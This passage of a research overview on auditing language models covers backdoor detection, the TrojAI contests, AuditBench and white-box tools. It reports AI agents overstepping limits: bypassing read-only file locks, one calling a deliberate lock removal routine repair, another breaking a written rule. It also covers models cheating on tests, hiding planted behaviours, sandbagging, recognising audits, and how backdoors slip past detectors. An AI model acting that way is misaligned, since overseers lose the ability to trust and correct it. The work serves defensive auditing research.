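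An outsider also knows less about the work that a model does inside the company, which is where these saboteurs mostly misbehaved. To imitate that setting, Souly and colleagues had to reconstruct Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by intercepting the requests it sent. They set four models to work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage of safety research. The judge flagged some transcripts, but all the ones that people reviewed were false alarms. Souly and colleagues add that they might have missed a model that was waiting for a trigger, or one that sabotaged work only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

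Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how much real materials improve the realism of audits. They showed a judge an audit transcript next to a real one and asked which was real, so a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. The judge chose audits built by Petri alone in 4.6% of comparisons, and in 32.8% when the auditing model could draw on real system prompts, tools and codebases. In these audits the target faced a programming test that it could not pass honestly, and it cheated about as often with the real materials as without them. Some of the materials, such as the code of a well-known charting library, are public, but a company's internal prompts and code are not.

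Insiders also have records of real use, and Anthropic and OpenAI have found troubling behaviour by monitoring their own internal traffic. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried a public substitute for such records, as Sheahan and Carroll did for ordinary chat. They took 100 real coding sessions from an open collection, cut each one at a natural break and had an auditing model continue it with a new target model. A judge rated the continuations as real 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios built from scratch. The comparison used only ten of the sessions, but it suggests that outsiders can make audits of ordinary coding work quite realistic, though not audits of work inside a particular company.

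### Missed scenarios and mistaken judges

Even a realistic audit covers only what someone thought of. Seven hundred seeds will not expose a loyalty to a politician whom none of them mentions, and Petri failed to find the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. Using a model to invent the scenarios does not solve this, because the model has its own leanings, which an audit for political bias can inherit. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions for an audit, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions charged towards the Democrats than any other model.

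Even a well-chosen seed may not produce the intended situation. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the target had to submit some code, its own login failed, and a colleague's valid login was in a nearby file. In several runs, the target never ran a command that would have revealed that login. Suppose this happens in 60 of 100 runs, and the target misuses the login in 4 of the other 40. The audit will report a misuse rate of 4%, although the target misused the login in 10% of the runs where it found it.

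Judges also make mistakes, though the better ones usually agree with people. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, and Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean the same order. GPT-5 often gave different scores when it judged the same transcript again. Lim and Neo had a person check 30 verdicts. Two of their three judges matched the person in every case the person could decide, but the third matched in only 7 of 10. That judge looked for file edits made when the user had only asked a question, and the person had not counted edits to comments and notes. The disagreement was over what counts as the behaviour, and an auditor has to settle that before any measured rate means much.

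Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditing model according to how concerning its transcripts looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressing target models into confessions. Rewarding it simply for the right verdict also failed, because it learned to announce conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target, but they also had to include targets with nothing planted in them to keep false positives rare. The best version of the auditing model mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario to see how the target's answers changed.

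People can correct these errors only in the transcripts they read, and large investigations produce too many to read in full. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, and in its report expressed doubts about how far to trust those models.

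### From odd behaviour to an objective

Real misbehaviour found in an audit may not come from a hidden objective. In Petri's whistleblowing scenarios, some target models tried to report acts that the scenario made explicitly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that these models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than any consistent drive to prevent harm.

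Google DeepMind's auditing tool, *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), examines such causes more closely. The researchers put Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive for sabotage. Gram's auditing model can simply simulate the setting and observe, whereas Petri's normally tries to provoke misbehaviour. The Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the runs. Lindner and colleagues attribute many of these cases to overeagerness, with models playing a role too fully or pursuing the assigned goal too hard. Gram also includes an experimental agent that reruns a case with details changed to find what drove the behaviour.

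When the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed nudges towards misbehaviour, the sabotage rate tended to fall close to zero. The artificial setting and the nudges may have caused most of the sabotage, but experience with Petri 2.0 suggests that realistic scenarios can also make a temptation easier to overlook. A model loyal to an outside party might also have no reason to act in any of the 17 jobs.

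Lim and Neo's locked-file scenario shows how changing one detail can narrow down the cause of a model's behaviour. The target had to edit a read-only file. Each of the three targets bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra discovered that someone had locked the file deliberately, removed the lock and described each step as a routine repair. On its own, that transcript looks like concealment. The researchers then repeated the scenario with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock, so they had probably treated it as a fault to fix. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still broke the rule in 13 runs. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and concluded, "I need to work around it."

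Disobeying a written rule is more serious, but Kimi K3 was still trying to finish the user's task, and Lim and Neo classify this as overeagerness, not sabotage. An auditor could test for a secret loyalty by keeping the task and the lock the same and changing who benefits from breaking the lock. An overeager model should break it about as often whoever benefits, while a secretly loyal model should break it more often when its principal benefits. But the auditor first has to guess who the principal might be.

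## Searching weights and activations for hidden behaviour

An auditor who questions a model has to guess what triggers the hidden behaviour, such as a particular phrase or the name of a principal. An auditor with white-box access can avoid this guessing, because the cause of the behaviour lies somewhere in the model's weights and activations.

Those numbers are either weights or activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types, while the model computes its activations afresh from each input. Suppose one unit of a network has weights of 0.5 and −2, multiplies its two inputs by them and adds the results. Inputs of 4 and 1 give an activation of 0, and inputs of 4 and 0 give an activation of 2. A language model does this with billions of weights arranged in layers, each of which works on the activations of the layer before.

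A backdoor is always present in the weights, but it may show in the activations only when the input contains the trigger. An auditor can therefore search the weights without knowing the trigger, though it is hard to tell what any single weight does. Activations are easier to interpret because the auditor knows which text produced them, but the auditor may need to find text that contains the trigger.

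| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | The weights, and usually a set of other models known to be clean or backdoored | A probability that the model has a backdoor | Flags an odd but clean model, or misses a backdoor spread thinly over a large one |
| Trigger inversion | A model the auditor can run and take gradients from, and some ordinary inputs | A candidate trigger and how often it works | Finds a weakness that nobody planted |
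| Linear probe | Activations from two labelled kinds of example | A score for each new input | Picks up some other difference between the two kinds |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | A list of the features active in each input | Has no feature for the behaviour, or has one with a misleading label |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in words | An answer in words | Gives a plausible answer that the activations do not support |

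### The TrojAI contests

Much of the evidence on weight statistics and trigger inversion comes from a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the programme is meant for cases where an agency receives a finished AI system and wants to check it for trojans, the programme's word for backdoors, before using it. One example is a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but labels anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

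*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, for tasks that ranged from reading traffic signs to spotting malware and answering questions. In each round, competing teams developed detectors on labelled models, then sent the detectors to NIST. NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen, using machines cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Most rounds also had a third set of models, to show whether a team had tuned its detector to the second set through repeated submissions.

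The main score was the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Statistics of the weights

One team's detector summarised each layer by figures such as its largest, smallest and average weight, then learned from the labelled models which combinations of figures went with trojans. Another team looked only at the last layer of image classifiers, which has one row of weights for each category. If a trigger has to make the classifier label any picture "speed limit", the "speed limit" row must outweigh the picture's evidence for other categories, so its weights have an unusually large sum. A standard test for a single outlier among the row sums can then identify that row.

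Such methods are fast and can work very well on small models. The first team reached an AUC of 0.99 on models that classify PDF files as safe or malicious and 0.95 on question-answering models, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures. With the task and type of trigger held fixed, its accuracy fell as the models grew. A backdoor in a small network needs large changes to a few weights, but in a large network it can be spread across many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues warn that accuracy may also fall because a larger model yields more statistics, so the detector needs more labelled models to learn from. Size does not explain every low score, since the same team scored only 0.72 on small models that classify network traffic.

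Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that needs no labelled models. It computes a statistic from a fine-tuned language model's weights, without running the model, and ranks every item in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the ranking rule before building the test backdoors, so the rule could not have been tuned to them. The top-ranked item belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, both base models have well under a billion weights, and the rule failed on eight models built to resist it. In each of those eight, the trigger still ranked first at some of the places scanned, but something else outranked it overall, and an auditor would not know which place to trust.

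### Working backwards to a trigger

Reese and colleagues think trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as models grew. To search an image classifier this way, the auditor puts a patch on pictures of stop signs, uses gradients to find which changes to the patch push the model towards "speed limit", makes those changes and repeats. If someone planted a trigger, the search tends to arrive at a small patch that works on nearly every picture.

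The auditor does not know which category the attacker chose, and searching every category in full takes a long time. The K-Arm method works on one category at a time and prioritises those whose patches are small or shrinking fast, which cut scanning time by 62–99%.

Text is harder because a word cannot change by a small amount. PICCOLO, a method from the same group, replaces the unknown trigger word with a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually adjusts the proportions. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the words that dominate the mixture, without trying to recover the exact phrase. On 3,839 models from three language rounds and two other kinds of attack, its AUC was around 0.9.

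A search for a backdoor's trigger may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful responses from backdoored language models. An attacker can prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

For large language models, the winning method, BAIT, searched for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A model trained to respond to a secret phrase with "Click this link for more information" will tend to finish that sentence once it has started it, even without the phrase. BAIT gives the model ordinary questions, starts the answer with each item in the vocabulary, and looks for a continuation that the model produces with high confidence whatever the question. It scored a perfect 1.00 in the TrojAI language-model round of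 April 2024. Another team also scored 1.00 by measuring how strongly the model had memorized particular sequences.

That round had only 12 hidden models, and its trojans were easy ones. Each tied a fixed phrase to a fixed response and worked more than 95% of the time. Given only the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words. The Software Engineering Institute, one of the testing partners, took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tried them on models whose triggers worked less reliably. In the worst case, performance dropped to about the level of guessing. On an earlier set of question-answering models, less reliable triggers had made little difference, typically lowering performance by less than 0.05.

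The testers also began to plant triggers that changed the kind of response a model gave without fixing its exact wording. One trigger made the model answer correctly and then advertise an invented product, with a new advertisement written to suit each question. In the next detection round for language models, in October 2024, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6 on 136 hidden models. The new triggers may explain much of the drop, because they give BAIT no fixed sentence to find, but the teams also had only 11 labelled models to learn from.

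### Scanners for open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight language model, alter it and republish it, so users have good reason to scan these models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner in February that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the intended response. According to AI News, it relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize their poisoned training examples, and on distinctive patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the other words in its input. Reese and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small test on a model with 9 billion weights. The trigger word drew more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in a clean copy.

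*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed malicious output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

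The published test included only thirteen clean models, too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. If 1 downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 4% of flagged models would be backdoored at a 20% false-positive rate, compared with about 47% at a 1% rate.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about memorization on a different backdoor, one triggered by a tone of obsession with a fictional franchise rather than by a set phrase. The researchers had the model write 512 passages with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have triggered it. But the passage did stand out when the researchers scored all 512 by how differently the suspect model and a comparison model processed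 them. An auditor therefore gets more evidence from this kind of scan by also having another model to compare.

A high detection rate can be misleading if the scanner also flags clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which another scanner correctly labelled all three backdoored models as backdoored, but also labelled all five clean models "suspicious" because each showed some anomaly. A buyer who avoided every flagged model would have rejected all eight.

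### Natural trojans, and the trouble with repairs

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and some pointed to real weaknesses. A model can learn a shortcut from clean data, such as treating a grassy background as a sign that a picture shows a cow. Someone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much as an attacker exploits a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities.

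To look for exploitable weaknesses in clean models, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4–14% of all clean models. The misjudged models had often received more adversarial training (practice on deliberately misleading inputs), but not in every round. The laboratory did not show that each misjudged model contained an exploitable weakness, since the detectors may have shared a blind spot.

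A second experiment searched directly for patches that would fool traffic-sign classifiers. Some of the most effective patches found on backdoored models reproduced the planted trigger. When the researchers excluded those, patches worked about as often on clean models as on backdoored ones. These natural weaknesses were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which the testers had designed to work almost every time. High reliability is therefore a clue that somebody planted a trigger, but an attacker willing to accept occasional success can remove that clue by making the trigger less reliable.

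Ex-Ray tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones by checking which features a trigger changes. Suppose a face-recognition model distinguishes Alex from Brian only by the nose. If a patch makes the model identify Alex as Brian by changing the nose features, it exploits a difference the model legitimately uses, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If the patch works through unrelated features, Ex-Ray still flags it as a possible backdoor. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of one existing detector by 17–41%.

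Detectors also transferred poorly. Some that did well in one image round did badly in another with the same task, and adapting a method from images to text took substantial rework. At least one detector, built for game-playing agents, did transfer well. It measured how small changes in an agent's input affected its choices, and it reached an AUC of 0.98 in a new type of maze without adjustment.

TrojAI also tested ways of removing trojans, and scored the repairs by a measure called fidelity:

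F = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × U₁/U₀

Here A is the share of attempts in which the trigger works, U is the model's score on ordinary tasks, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. A repair that cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and lowers ordinary performance from 60 to 57 scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. On the language-model leaderboard of late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52 and left the triggers working about 66% of the time. Even that score overstates how well the repair works, because a clean model counts as fully repaired if it keeps its ordinary performance. Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to about 40%, but the repaired models then scored 25% on a test with four choices per question, no better than guessing.

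Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing hidden behaviour remains an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that none is left. If an auditor finds such behaviour, the developer may therefore have to choose between discarding an expensive model and using one that is only partly repaired.

### Probes, features and descriptions in words

Researchers use weight statistics and trigger inversion to look for evidence of a backdoor. Methods that read activations can also help explain what a model is doing at a given moment. The simplest is the linear probe. In TrojAI's version, researchers collected activations from inputs that did and did not set off a trojan, averaged each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then measured how far the activations from a new input pointed in that direction.

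Researchers tested probes for trojans on 40 language models. For the typical trojan, the probe at the best layer had an AUC of 0.99, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth or fifth of 32 layers. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results somewhat inflates the AUC. A larger problem is that the probes were trained on inputs containing the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor does not have.

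*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. But such a probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it before release.

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this problem. It is a second, smaller network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and to rebuild the original activations from those features. People then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it. In one TrojAI experiment, the features seemed to stand for ideas such as quantity, past time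 and music.

The same experiment tested whether any feature represented a trojan. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of two small question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored with the trigger "playfully". If the autoencoders had isolated the trojan, the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. It appeared to do so in several layers, but the harmless control word "talkative" had the same effect, as did comparisons between ordinary passages. The researchers therefore could not conclude that they had found a trojan feature.

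*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continued English text in French or German when given a trigger. Features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch, and activating some of them could cause it without the trigger. An auditor who found only the detecting feature would know that the model had detected something, but not how its output would change.

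An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whose interests the model is considering. It answers in ordinary language rather than with a list of features. Reese and colleagues describe a related technique, in which researchers copy an activation from one model into a middle layer of a second, whose output puts some of the activation's content into words. The auditor does not have to decide beforehand what to look for. However, a fluent language model can produce a sensible answer from the question alone. A simple control is to give the oracle activations from unrelated text, because an answer that stays the same cannot have come from the activations.

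### Checking an interpretation without an answer key

NIST knew which models it had tampered with, so it could mark every verdict right or wrong. Nobody has such a list for a released model, so an auditor has to check results another way, and the methods differ in how much checking they allow. If inversion finds a trigger, anyone can type it in and see whether it works. If a method finds a feature, the auditor can suppress it and see whether the behaviour stops. A high probability from weight statistics gives the auditor no trigger or feature to test. An oracle's answer has to be confirmed by another method.

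Even if suppressing a feature stops a behaviour, the auditor may not know whether the model has a hidden objective. Suppose a feature labelled "government contractor" is active whenever a coding assistant leaves a security hole, and suppressing it makes the holes disappear. The feature may be part of a hidden objective, or it may help the model understand the contractor's unusual requirements. In the second case, the model without the feature writes simpler code with fewer places for a mistake. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor could change only the customer, as in the loyalty test with the locked file, and see whether the holes and the feature change together. If they do, that is better evidence than a persuasive label, because the interpretation correctly predicted a result that was not used to form it.

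Negative results are harder to check. An auditor sees only what a tool extracts from the activations, whereas Casper and colleagues' example of political flattery assumed that the auditor could tell whether they carry any information about the user's politics. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and TrojAI's autoencoders failed to isolate a trojan known to be there. A failed search is therefore evidence of absence only to the extent that the same tool has found similar things in similar models. For some kinds of network, the theorems on undetectable backdoors show that no efficient search of the weights could find them.

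These methods have almost no track record on broad secret loyalties. The contests and scanners tested models in which a particular kind of input triggered a particular kind of response, and the search methods depend on that link. A model that judges for itself when to help its principal may have no trigger to reconstruct and no fixed sentence to complete. Probes and features might still detect that the model is processing information about the principal, but they would detect the same thing in an honest model asked to summarise the principal's speech.

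## How audit tools compare on models with planted behaviours

Researchers usually test a new audit tool on models they chose themselves, so a tool may score higher than its rivals only because it was tested on easier models. A fair comparison requires the same models, investigator and scoring for every tool. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) provided all three.

The benchmark has 56 models, all made from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others need a particular context, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on example conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either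 a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Before this last step, the document-trained models confessed in about half of the tests designed to make them do so.

The investigator is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every setting it can chat with the target and add to its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 settings it has an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the agent must submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each setting, for 896 runs per setting. Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, but they can succeed at one. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found a planted objective in an earlier audit.

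### Why the task is easier than a real audit

The AuditBench agent is told that the model it is auditing has a planted behaviour, so it never has to determine whether there is one. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results do not measure false positives.

Allowing the agent ten guesses also makes success easier. If each guess had an independent 4.3% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right 1 − 0.957^10 ≈ 36% of the time, which is about how often the agent succeeded with chat alone. Real guesses are not independent, and the agent's top guess probably has a much better than 4.3% chance of being right. But even in a successful run, most of the ten guesses are likely to be wrong, and an auditor of a real model has no answer key to show which guess is right.

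*Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same investigator with a stricter rule. A session succeeds only if the final report names the exact preference, such as one for Fanta. But the investigator's search is already narrowed to preferences.

### Results by tool and by training

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
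| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all get the target to write something other than an ordinary reply. Text completion has it continue raw text with no chat format, the second technique has it write the user's next message, and prefilling has it continue a reply that someone else has begun. Models trained to hide a behaviour when they answer as an assistant may reveal it in these other forms. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all on the target and gives the agent every result. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, so the gain came from the number and variety of the prompts.

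How the target was trained mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger training. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. Since its overall average was 58.0%, it must have averaged only about 31% on the other two. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

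Petri's low score partly reflects its default seed instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The summaries did help the agent recognise models that defer to users who are wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it recognised models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. An auditor who used both methods separately and pooled the findings might do better than with either alone.

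### Scepticism about regulation and favouritism towards researchers

One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version that was trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs through chat, and in 8 of 16 with a list of features from sparse autoencoders. The features came from the model's activations on 50 general questions. Several concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to keep asking about AI policy until the bias showed.

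This is a success for a white-box tool, but other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles led the agent to the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, and prefilling and text completion with a helper each did so in 15.

Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. The tools that read activations probably failed because they were run on general questions, in which nobody claimed to work at Anthropic. When the model was made to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they were Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with the weaker training against confession.

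The target had effectively reproduced the trigger from its training data, so the agent did not have to guess it. The same technique might reveal a principal's name if an attacker had planted a loyalty by training the model on similar conversations. If an aim arose without such examples, the messages might contain nothing as recognizable.

### Evidence that an agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent, by having a model judge whether the tools' output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

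Agents often underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion without a helper was available, the agent never called it. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway, which wasted the chance to move the target away from its usual responses.

A noisy tool can also draw an agent away from methods that work. Agents that read the Petri summaries tested the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those tests to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering adds a direction to the target's activations that should make its answers more truthful, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. On the easiest group of models, Petri summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points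 and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

The third difficulty is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which points towards this behaviour. The agents missed the behaviour because they asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, and although the Petri summaries described this directly, the agents mistook it for flattery.

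Judging whether a feature fits a known behaviour is much easier than identifying an unknown behaviour from a long list of features. A developer who knows the planted behaviour can therefore truthfully report that a tool's output contains the answer, even when an investigator would not find it there.

### Stronger investigators and newer tools

A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might close some of this gap. *How good are slop vestigators* tests newer models on another benchmark, MessageBoardAuditBench, in which a model investigates data and reports what it finds. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it was poor at choosing which findings to report. Asking for a longer report raised its coverage of the findings by 6 percentage points, more than any other model's. So even a very capable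 model can find relevant evidence and leave it out. The scores are not comparable with AuditBench's because the tasks differ.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since retrained some of the models and rerun their tests. Text completion with a helper now reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

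The adapter also produces many false reports, often of behaviours from its own training. On two models trained to sandbag, 33.0% of its responses reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that do not sandbag. One such response therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. In another test, the target had 52 behaviours that served a single hidden aim, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. The adapter drew out 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but never the aim itself. An auditor could therefore find many of the behaviours and still have to work out the hidden objective.

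Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a model's speed of learning as evidence. They fine-tune it on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small random share p of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly. The measure is

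R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this limited training, and e(1) is the same score when all the trainable weights can change. At p = 5%, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.64 for pretending to have run code, which an earlier search had shown it sometimes does. It scored 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

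Nobody had planted the pretence about running code, so this result is more relevant to ordinary models than most AuditBench results. The method also distinguished the Qwen3-14B versions of seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model. Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly. An auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger, but needs to suspect roughly the right behaviour. Nobody has yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

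An auditor who has the original model can also look for what fine-tuning changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a white-box method of this kind made large gains on AuditBench's document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on the conversation-trained ones. A black-box method that compares the two models' word choices performed about as well. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, agents that compared two models beat agents that examined only one when the change was subtle. They still missed a planted secret behaviour, though the researchers attribute this to the test model.

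### The case for white-box access

On the AuditBench models with the stronger training, white-box tools did worse than chat alone by an average of more than 3 percentage points. One might have expected them to do better, because the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but not inspection of their internals. The result seems at first to count against Casper and colleagues' claim that rigorous audits need white-box access. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter called it a meaningful setback for hopes of auditing models through their internals. Another agreed but thought it counted mainly against today's methods, since researchers have explored few of the possible ones. The second reading seems fairer, because AuditBench tested only five white-box tools.

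The three best tools need control over the raw text that the model receives or over the start of its reply. A company's API may allow neither, so the benchmark does not show that ordinary customer access is enough. An auditor limited to normal chat would have the same access as the agent that succeeded 35.5% of the time. An auditor with the weights can use every black-box technique as well as the white-box ones, so wider access can hurt an audit only by distracting the auditor.

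Casper and colleagues would expect white-box tools to matter most when a model's explanations are missing or false. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested this with 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some models explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false rule. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, reading them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were absent or false, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

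### Narrow fine-tunes of one base model

All of AuditBench's main results come from one base model with behaviours added by narrow fine-tuning. Such training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's internals, so these models may be easier to audit than one whose aim developed over months of varied training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps on models with planted behaviours would also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

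The training can also damage a model in ways that affect the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a different method but the same hidden rules. The originals had lost some of their ability to chat, and retraining restored much of it. They tested the logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they most favour. It tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when the model's general abilities had recovered more. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), where the tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. A white-box tool that fails on a damaged test model may therefore still work on a healthy one.

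AuditBench also had a fault of this kind. An error in the training data caused some of the models with the stronger training against confession to finish a reply and then invent the user's next message. The worst affected model did this in about two thirds of its responses in a targeted test. Sheshadri and colleagues found the problem by scanning more than 11,000 investigation transcripts, then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

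## Models that act differently when tested

The AuditBench models had learned to deny their planted behaviours, but they had not been taught to recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. Auditors who question a model assume that it acts in tests much as it does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. The model can behave differently during the test, as the software in some diesel cars did when it recognised an emissions test. Sandbagging, or underperforming on a test, can make a dangerous model look too weak to do harm.

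Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each ordinary conversation, recognises a share a of an auditor's tests, and always behaves well in those. The auditor then sees misbehaviour at the rate

observed rate = (1 − a) × p

If a model recognises 90% of the tests, only 210 of 2,100 clean results are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. The rule of three then puts the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour at about 1 in 70, rather than 1 in 700. If the model recognises every test, the clean results give no bound at all. Auditors seldom know what share of the tests a model recognises.

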